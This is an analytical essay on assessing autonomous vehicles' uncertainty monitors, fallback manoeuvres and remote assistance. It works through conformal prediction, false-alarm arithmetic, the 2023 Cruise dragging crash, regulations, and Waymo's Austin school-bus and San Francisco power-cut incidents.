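Some monitors take current driving conditions into account. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents one for a self-parking car. It combines dropout uncertainty with measurements of rain, fog, light and speed in a network of linked probabilities. If it starts to rain, the monitor recalculates the probability that the car will detect a pedestrian. Experts supply the initial probabilities and can correct them later with data.

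The same researchers used simulation results to learn the ODD's limits automatically, but the published rules show why people need to check them. In some light and fog conditions, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it unless the rain is very heavy. The first rule may be missing an upper speed limit. Even with that limit added, a car outside its ODD at 50 km/h could get back inside by speeding up.

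### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a known error rate, even if the system's own probabilities are poor. Suppose the system forecasts whether a cyclist will go straight, turn left or stop. The developer collects 19 past cases with known outcomes and scores each as 1 minus the probability the system had assigned to what the cyclist did. An outcome the system had given a 95% probability scores 0.05, while one it had given only 10% scores 0.9.

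The developer then sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest. A new cyclist appears, whose score nobody can calculate yet because the outcome is unknown. If this case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It has an 18 in 20 chance of landing in one of the first 18 places, and whenever it does, it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the old scores. With a 10% error allowance, that score is therefore the threshold. For $n$ cases and an error allowance $\alpha$, the developer takes the score in position

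$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$.

Say the 18th smallest score is 0.82. The system keeps every answer whose score would be 0.82 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.18. If it gives the new cyclist a 0.55 chance of going straight, 0.30 of turning left and 0.15 of stopping, the set is "straight or left", and the car has to plan for both. The guarantee is that

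$$P(\text{true answer is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the sets are larger and less useful. Strict allowances need many more cases. For a 1% allowance, 19 cases would require the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to keep every answer. The developer would need at least 99 cases.

The 90% is an average over all the samples of 19 cases the developer might have collected. There is about a one in 12 chance that the actual sample gives a threshold that covers less than 80% of new cases. The 90% is also an average over kinds of scene. If 95% of scenes are in daylight and 5% are at night, the prediction sets can cover 92% of daylight scenes but only 52% of night scenes and still reach 90% overall. Marques and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual scene from finite data without extra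 assumptions.

They dealt with part of this problem by setting separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths and giving more weight to past scenes that resembled the current one. This increased the share of collision-causing paths that the monitor flagged to 89.6% with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos, close to the 90% target. With a single threshold for both kinds of path, the figures were 70.9% and 66.7%. But the separate thresholds and weighting also led to false alarms on 51.8% of safe paths with Qwen and 44.5% with Cosmos.

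The argument about the 20 places fails if the new case is of a different kind from the old ones. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of robots that call for help, states that the guarantee formally holds only when calibration and test data come from the same distribution. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) shows how much the place can matter. It uses recorded drives to calculate how many metres to subtract from a car's predicted clearance so that the actual clearance is at least as large as the result in 90% of drives. With a simple forecast of other traffic, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. For a predicted clearance of 1 metre, the Pittsburgh data would therefore support a guarantee of 0.85 metres, while the Singapore data would support none. Each city had only 50 calibration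 drives, and a few large errors produced the Singapore figure, but a safety margin is meant to cover rare large errors.

A forecast that focused on the worst of the likely futures was much steadier, with corrections of 0.02 to 0.24 metres across the three cities. On the combined data, it let the researchers certify 87.3% of planned paths as collision-free, up from 68.7%, but it also wrongly certified 3 of 150 test drives instead of 1. Both error counts are well within the 10% allowance and too small to compare firmly, but they show that certifying more paths doesn't automatically make the certificates safer.

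Coverage is harder to guarantee over a long sequence of decisions. If each decision has a 90% chance of being covered and errors are independent, ten decisions in a row are all covered only 35% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical and each action changes what the car meets next. One solution is to calibrate on whole drives, using the worst error in each drive as its score. Chang and Ahmed do this in their theory, but their experiment used one planning decision per drive. They claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving, which would require calibrating the complete system over full drives.

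### Rules for when to ask

A robot can use a set of answers to decide when to ask for help. It acts if the set contains one action and asks if it contains more than one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) builds this rule into a method called KnowNo. For example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists four possible actions plus "an option not listed here" and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If actions for both bowls remain, the robot asks which bowl the person meant.

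For tasks with several steps, the researchers scored each task by the system's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the guarantee covered the whole task. They used 400 calibration cases and adjusted the threshold so that it would be adequate for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

In a food-sorting test with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of its tasks when it could ask a person for help and 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Under a simpler rule with similar success, it asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. With a weaker language model on kitchen tasks, the plans still met their 85% target, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee assumes that the robot describes the scene accurately and that the person answers correctly. A robot in a kitchen can also wait a few seconds for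 a reply, but a moving car needs a safe way to do so.

KnowNo's rule hands over decisions far too often when applied directly to driving, because several slightly different paths are usually acceptable. In the driving test reported in *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025), KnowNo handed 100% of decisions to a person. SafePath's own method hands over only when the remaining paths differ substantially. Raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the handover rate from 0 to 35%, so the developer's choice of this threshold largely determines how often the car hands over decisions.

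SafePath's safety argument has a gap. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of candidate paths probably contains a safe one, but the car could still pick an unsafe one from that set. The guarantee extends to the chosen path only if similar paths are equally safe. SafePath measures similarity by comparing written descriptions, and "pass the cyclist with a wide gap" is worded much like "pass the cyclist with a narrow gap", which is less safe. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, the average collision rate was 0.20% without the conformal step and 0.13% with it. That test allowed no handovers, so it doesn't show whether they help.

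Later work on robots applies the same idea in other ways. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal sets for a model that checks a robot's proposed actions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and counting failures, because one doubtful decision can affect everything after it. An assessor of driverless cars should prefer evidence from complete tasks, because it shows whether the whole trip was safe with the asking rule in place. The monitor by Marques and colleagues could also support an asking rule. With Qwen, its set contained both "safe" and "unsafe" for 37.6% of test images, and the researchers suggest treating those cases differently from a clear "unsafe".

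### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 scene in 100,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 99% of hazardous scenes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10 million scenes, the results would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous scenes (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Other scenes (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only 99 of 100,098 alarms are correct, or about 0.1%. If the car meets one new scene a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds, while the car meets a real hazard about every 28 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 safe scenes.

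Test results can overstate how often a system's alarms would be correct on the road, because hazards are far more common in test sets. In the test by Marques and colleagues, 16% of the images showed a path that would cause a collision, and about a quarter of the alarms with Qwen were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 scene in 100,000 contained a hazard, about 1 alarm in 58,000 would be correct.

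Developers can combine two monitors so that the car acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 98 of the 100 hazards and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 9% of alarms would be correct. Errors are seldom independent, however. Spray from a lorry, for example, can confuse both monitors at once. Requiring an alarm to last several frames also removes many false ones, but it uses up time the car may need for braking. Uber used a one-second delay to deal with false alarms, and it held back braking before the fatal crash in Tempe.

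A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If each alarm only slows the car slightly, a thousand false alarms may be acceptable for each collision avoided, but a thousand emergency stops in traffic would create new dangers. Assessors should therefore ask for both the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving and the share of hazards missed. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of hazards, testers need about 300 hazardous scenes without a miss. If 1 in 100,000 scenes is hazardous, a fleet would have to drive through about 30 million scenes to find that many, so testers have to stage most of them.

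### Confident mistakes

The hardest errors to catch are those the system makes with high confidence. Suppose it gives the cyclist a 0.97 chance of going straight. The conformal set then contains a single answer, and a car following KnowNo's rule would proceed without asking. If the cyclist turns left, the guarantee still holds because it allows a 10% error rate.

Each method in this section can miss such a mistake. Networks in an ensemble are trained on the same data, so if none of the training images shows a kangaroo, all five may confidently classify it as a deer. A novelty detector may miss a change in meaning on a familiar-looking street, such as a police officer overriding the traffic lights. Comparing a car's path with its stated reason fails when both come from the same misreading of the scene. In a set of hazardous scenes that Yu, Feng and Elbaum picked by hand, 5 of the 15 unsafe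 paths matched the model's stated plan.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help much either. In the calibration table, 50 of the 240 errors come at 99% confidence, and they remain even when the car abstains from half its decisions.

To find confident mistakes, testers can ask the developer to train a copy of the network on data that excludes one category, such as wheelchair users, and then check whether the copy's uncertainty rises when it is shown a wheelchair user. If it labels the wheelchair user as a cyclist with high confidence, the real system will probably be just as confident about other things missing from its training data. Testers can also sort all recorded errors by confidence and, starting with the most confident, check whether any independent evidence, such as a lidar measurement or the object's past positions, contradicted the system's answer. Where none did, better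 monitoring of the same signals would not have helped, and the car needs a safety margin that doesn't depend on its confidence, such as a lower speed past parked vans.

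## Judging what the vehicle does when it is unsure

Noticing uncertainty helps only if the car then does something safe. It has seven main options, and none of them is safe everywhere.

| Action | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The doubt is about something ahead, and drivers behind have room to react | Fast traffic is close behind, or the car is crossing rail tracks |
| Wait for a clearer view | The car is clear of junctions and crossings, in slow traffic | The car blocks a junction or an emergency vehicle |
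| Take another route | The car notices the problem before the last turning | The only detour is outside the ODD |
| Pull over | The car knows its position and what is beside and beneath it | The car has just hit something it can't identify |
| Stop in lane | Traffic is slow, or a fault makes steering unsafe | Traffic is fast, or the lane crosses rail tracks |
| Hand control to an occupant | A Level 3 user is ready and has time to take in the scene | The hazard is seconds away, or nobody aboard can drive |
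| Ask a remote person | The car can stay safe until the answer arrives | The decision can't wait, or the connection is poor |

Waiting makes sense only if the missing information is likely to arrive. A vehicle that is unsure whether a school bus's lamps are flashing is likely to find out by waiting, but it is unlikely to find out whether a child is hidden behind a parked van.

The cause of the problem also limits where the car can stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to end its trip early, from a failed power supply to flash ice and passengers who interfere with the controls. A car in heavy rain may still be able to reach a car park, while one losing power may not. Engineers call the drive to a minimal risk condition a minimal risk manoeuvre.

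### Why stopping can be dangerous

"Minimal" means only that the risk is the lowest available at that moment. Kröger and Brettin stress that this risk can still be unacceptably high, especially in a freeway lane.

Suppose a car stops in its lane, and a lorry hides it from the next driver until that driver is 50 metres away. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the cars in the earlier dry-road examples. From 50 km/h, the driver stops in about 35 metres and avoids the car. From 110 km/h, stopping would take about 113 metres, so the driver hits the car at more than 100 km/h.

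The hard shoulder is usually much safer, but getting there can be risky for a faulty car. Kröger and Brettin describe how the car might swerve into a faster lane, or a remote operator might lose the connection halfway. Rejoining fast traffic later adds to the risk. They worked through five of their causes in brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, so their analysis is a guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

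A stopped car can also do harm without hitting anything. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency complained that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. In 2025, a delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car by hand.

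The problem gets worse when many cars react to the same event. Tandon and colleagues also cite about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. Pulling over may be a reasonable response to a storm for one car, but a whole fleet may not have enough kerb space to do the same.

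Tandon and colleagues chose these cases because stopping had gone badly, so the cases can't show what share of stops cause harm. But they show that a collision count can leave out serious consequences, such as an ambulance arriving four minutes late because of a stationary car.

Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping a car out of any area where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive there well. This would rule out some bridges and tunnels without shoulders, which is a loss for a taxi service. A less restrictive rule for rail crossings and fire station exits is that the car enters only if it can see enough free space to leave on the other side. That doesn't help if the car breaks down halfway across, so the operator also needs a quick way to move it.

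An assessor can test this by triggering the same sensor fault in different places, such as just before a rail crossing, on the crossing, outside a fire station and on a freeway with a shoulder. If the car stops the same way every time, its fallback does not take location into account.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known failure of a fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human driver hit a woman and fled. According to Carrier Management (2024), that driver was one car length ahead in the next lane, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then pulled over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), Fortune (2024) reported. She was severely injured but survived.

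Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) describes the published result as a 109-page legal report and a redacted 86-page technical report. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions. That is a good reason to be cautious about the legal report, but Exponent's technical findings are unflattering to Cruise.

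According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the collision. After the collision, the software made three errors.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software also misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the car's programmed response was to pull over. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. Finally, the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it tried to pull over to roughly where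 it already was. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

Pulling over is sensible after another car scrapes a door, because it clears the lane, but in this collision it was safe only if the car had classified the impact correctly. A better rule would work even if the classification were wrong. For example, after any contact the car could stay where it is until it has accounted for every person it was tracking just before. Here, a pedestrian had been right in front of the car and dropped out of its records at the moment of impact, which should have been reason enough to stay put. Uber's car in Tempe likewise discarded information it needed.

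Under such a rule, cars would sometimes block a lane after a trivial bump until someone had checked the cameras. On a city street, that is a small drawback compared with the risk of dragging a person. On a freeway, the danger from traffic behind makes the drawback much larger, and the developer would have to show how quickly the check can happen.

Cruise's statements to regulators also became a scandal. It initially told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune cites. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event in several meetings, but transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the car pull over, and Cruise staff didn't mention it. Quinn Emanuel criticised this but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in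 aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One of its reasons, as Cruise later acknowledged, was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Several executives left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce.

If the record had ended when the car first came to rest, the fallback would have appeared to work. Assessors should therefore ask for data from the first sign of trouble until someone has taken the car away or put it safely back in service.

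### Proceed, wait or ask: a worked decision

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped school bus and can't make out its lamps. The car estimates a 2% chance that the bus is loading children. The penalties in this example are invented and in arbitrary units: 1,000 for wrongly passing a loading bus, 5 for waiting, and 1 for contacting a remote helper.

Proceeding has an expected cost of $0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$, four times the cost of waiting. If the car asks, it passes a loading bus only when the bus is loading and the helper fails to notice. With a helper error rate of $h$, asking therefore costs

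$$1 + h \times 20$$

At a 10% error rate that comes to 3, so the car should ask rather than wait. At 30% it comes to 7, so the car should wait. Asking and waiting are equally good at 20%.

The best choice also depends on how likely the danger is. The table keeps the helper's error rate at 10%.

| Chance that the bus is loading | Proceed | Wait | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 1.1 | Proceed |
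| 2% | 20 | 5 | 3 | Ask |
| 6% | 60 | 5 | 7 | Wait |

Asking is the best option when the probability of danger is between about 0.11% and 4%. Above that range, the car should wait, because the helper misses one loading bus in ten. The car's estimate therefore has to be well calibrated. If the car estimates 2% when the true probability is 6%, it will ask when it should wait.

The model weighs passing a loading bus against delay, whereas Texas law forbids passing one outright. When there is a 0.1% chance that the bus is loading, the model's rule is to proceed, so a fleet following it would pass about 1,000 loading buses in a million such encounters. The model's figure of 1,000 is also someone's choice, and the model doesn't account for the fact that children bear the risk while other people save time.

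The helper's error rate probably varies from case to case. The helper sees the scene through the same cameras as the software, so a lorry that hides the lamps from the software also blocks the helper's view of them. The model also does not account for helpers who hold the car back out of excessive caution.

The penalty for waiting, set at 5 here, also depends on the situation. It is lower if another second of video will settle the matter, and much higher on a freeway or a rail crossing. If it were 50, proceeding would have a lower penalty than waiting, at 20. The penalty for asking would rise too, because the car has to wait somewhere for the answer. The model also omits the option of creeping forward until the lamps come into view, as a sensible driver might.

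### What the UN, EU and Chinese rules require

The new UN rules, Regulation No. 185 and its companion global technical regulation, specify when a car must reach what they call a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for official guidance. Under the proposal, a car in this condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of end states include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

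This freedom makes sense because no single place is right for every fault, but it leaves a gap in reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition when it was necessary. The text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. A car that stops on a tram line could therefore count as a success. To me this is the most serious weakness in the UN approach, because cities have complained about stops like these. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain listed the definition of the condition and the duties that follow it among the open questions for the UN working group's October 2026 meeting.

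The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), are more specific about the stop. The car must come to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and should aim to slow by no more than 4 metres per second every second unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 117 metres from 110 km/h, so it has to anticipate the edge of its ODD at least that far ahead.

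Under the EU regulation, the car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, a standard that Kröger and Brettin cite, always requires a human to be involved. The regulation does not let a remote operator drive the car, but the operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, the car takes 9 seconds to clear 15 metres of rail tracks, which may be fast enough, but three minutes to cross the last 300 metres of a bridge.

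The EU text is less reassuring about crashes. The car must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until a check has shown that it is safe. A developer could argue that Cruise's car complied, since its pull-over was a fallback and not normal operation. China's recommended standard from 2024 has a plainer rule. The car should come to a standstill as soon as the system detects a collision, unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024).

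China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and that the standard specifies when a "minimal risk strategy" begins and how the car carries it out. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the February draft required a Level 3 car to use this strategy if its driver didn't respond, and that the strategy could include moving the car to a place where it would not hinder traffic.

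Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). This limits how long a badly placed car stays where it is, but 15 minutes is too long for an ambulance crew to wait.

### Handing control to an occupant

The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car may be watching a film when the car signals them to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane-keeping systems, gives them at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins its own fallback, except after a severe failure. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 300 metres in that time.

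Ten seconds is enough for many people but not for all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the slower drivers may have seen no need to hurry, so the upper figure probably overstates how long people need in an emergency. The wide range is still a reason not to design for the average driver.

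Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after taking the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds. At 110 km/h, that means more than a kilometre of unsteady driving, possibly through the roadworks that prompted the request.

Regulators are now working on these weaknesses. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed changes to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The car would stop the film when the handover begins and gradually reduce its control as the driver takes over. It could take control back if the driving became unsafe. If the driver still wasn't properly engaged when time ran out, the car would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition. China's new standard already requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver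 is able to take over, according to a ministry summary republished by 内蒙古新闻网 (Inner Mongolia News, 2026).

An assessor should look at how long the slowest drivers in a handover trial take to respond and what they do next. A useful test places a stalled car 15 seconds ahead at the moment of the handover request and counts the drivers who avoid it, not those who merely touch the wheel. The test should also include a driver who never responds, because the car must then reach a safe state on its own. A Level 3 car that can only stop in its lane is poorly equipped to do this on a freeway.

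### Waymo's targets for improper stops

A developer also needs a way to judge thousands of fallbacks together. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready for the road. One of them, "impeded progress", covers improper stops, strandings and slowings. The car recovers from a stop, but after a stranding someone has to retrieve it.

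Waymo compares the predicted rates of these events with targets. It looks at events near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips that end away from a depot with staff recovering the car, and the estimated contribution to collisions. The targets vary with location and fleet size. They can also account for duration, which matters because a simple count can mislead. A single stranding can block the road for 40 minutes, while ten 30-second stops block it for 5 minutes in total.

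Favarò and colleagues deliberately give no target figures, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criterion is. Even a low rate can produce many strandings in a large fleet. At a hypothetical rate of one every 100,000 miles, Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter would have included 333 strandings, or between three and four a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on where and when they happen, which an average per mile doesn't show. The average is the same whether ten cars strand themselves in one neighbourhood on one evening or ten do so over a month.

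The word "improper" needs a definition too. If Waymo counts a stop as proper whenever the car was unsure, a car that is often unsure could block many streets and still meet the target. City transport and fire departments keep their own records of blocked vehicles, and an assessor could compare those records with the company's count.

Pressure to reduce stops can also make a car take more risks. The easiest way to reduce them is to let the car keep driving when it is less certain, and some of the extra trips it completes will take it past loading buses or into closed lanes. Waymo's other criteria, which cover collisions and traffic law, should reveal this if the company applies them to the same software. An assessor should ask for all of these results from the same software version, roads and period, because a developer can improve either set of figures at the expense of the other.

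## Checking the remote help the vehicle relies on

In the school-bus example, asking a remote helper was the best choice only if the helper seldom made mistakes and the car could safely wait for an answer. Waymo had trouble with both conditions in the winter of 2025–26. In San Francisco, so many of its cars asked for help at once that the answers came late. In Austin, one of its cars asked about a school bus that was picking up children, and the helper gave the wrong answer.

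### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote help works. Their replies are the companies' own accounts, but they include much that was not public before.

The driving software usually initiates the request for remote help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as a typical reason for a request. When a Motional robotaxi meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. Waymo's cars sometimes request help as an extra check, even when they could confidently proceed. Tesla's passengers can also call for help.

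What remote helpers see and do varies by company. Zoox's helpers get what the car's sensors pick up, including sound, and the car's planned next move. Motional's get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Waymo's helpers have tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the company matches each request with someone certified for that task. They also respond after crashes. After the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, a helper in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

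The software stays in control of the car while it waits for a helper to answer. Waymo told Markey in its reply that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before then, so the company considers the raw number of requests immaterial to judging how well the software drives. That is a fair point, but an assessor still needs to know how many requests the software could not resolve.

All seven companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Waymo cites a video in which a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The safeguard works in that case because the car can detect the cyclist itself. It is much weaker when the car needs help interpreting what it detects. For example, a car that can't tell whether a bus's lamps are flashing has little basis for rejecting a helper's answer about them.

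### Advice and remote driving

Remote driving gives a distant person direct control of the steering, brakes or accelerator. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it allows this. Its staff may take control as a last resort once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and may then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a technician or a police officer. That would have been useful on many of the blocked streets described earlier.

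Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool similar to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Delay is a serious problem for remote driving. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to get back. A car travelling at 10 mph covers about 6 metres before it begins to brake, and a car at 2 mph covers just over 1 metre. When an operator is advising a car that has already stopped, a few tenths of a second of delay matter little compared with the several seconds the operator needs to look at the scene and answer.

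### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

Three drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a driver behind followed, but there was no crash.

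The car's own decision to stop was correct. If it had waited for the bus to move instead of asking for remote help, it would have obeyed Texas law.

The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how long they looked, or how busy or tired they were. All aspects of the incident are still under investigation, and the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The case is one of a series of school-bus violations, and NHTSA opened a further query into them in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

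*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely. The Waymo helpers who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. The bus was stationary with its signals on throughout, so a short delay would have made little difference to what the agent saw.

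The wording of the question is a more promising place to look, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus, that its lamps are off, or that the helper can't see them. A car that has stopped for a bus should proceed only if the road is clear and "no" means that the lamps are off.

A yes-or-no question also makes it easy for a tired or hurried person to give the usual answer. Suppose a helper receives 1,000 such questions, and the bus is loading in 20 of them. A helper who answers "No" every time without looking is right 98% of the time but misses all 20. A careful helper who misses one loading bus and wrongly answers "Yes" for 29 of the others is right only 97% of the time. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents by correctness and handling time. If correctness means overall accuracy,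 the helper who never looks would score better on both measures than the careful one. Waymo may well count the two kinds of error separately, but it doesn't say so in its letter.

A safer question would be "Are the red lamps flashing, off or out of view?" The car would move only if the answer was "off". The software could also require the helper to click on the unlit lamps, which is hard to do without looking at them. A second helper would catch some mistakes, but not those caused by a blocked camera view.

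### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and traffic jams followed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than helpers could answer, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

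San Francisco officials later questioned Waymo at a public hearing. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. That is about one for every 110 successful crossings, but the true number may be higher. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reported that Waymo's lawyer declined to tell state officials how many cars had stalled because of delayed confirmations, calling the number a trade secret. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said stalled cars had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the substation.

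The head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help move Waymo cars at at least four intersections, and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo took responsibility for the communication gaps.

The cause is less settled than Waymo's post suggests. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Before Waymo published its explanation, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the helpers made, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests might have been poor. Each problem would need a different remedy. Adding helpers, for example, would not fix a failed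 network. Waymo could settle this by publishing when each stopped car asked for help, when an answer reached it and what it did next.

Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first achieves nothing. A system that treats each car separately may answer them in the wrong order, and the jam may then last longer than it would from the shortage of helpers alone.

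Waymo responded by giving its whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and to keep updating its training for first responders. The confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and had worked in smaller power cuts.

Relying less on confirmation is sensible if helpers almost always agreed with the cars, but risky if they often caught mistakes. Waymo presumably knows how often helpers overruled a car at a dark signal. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, the checks added little safety, but at once in 100, dropping the checks would have let through about 70 mistakes in 7,000 unchecked crossings.

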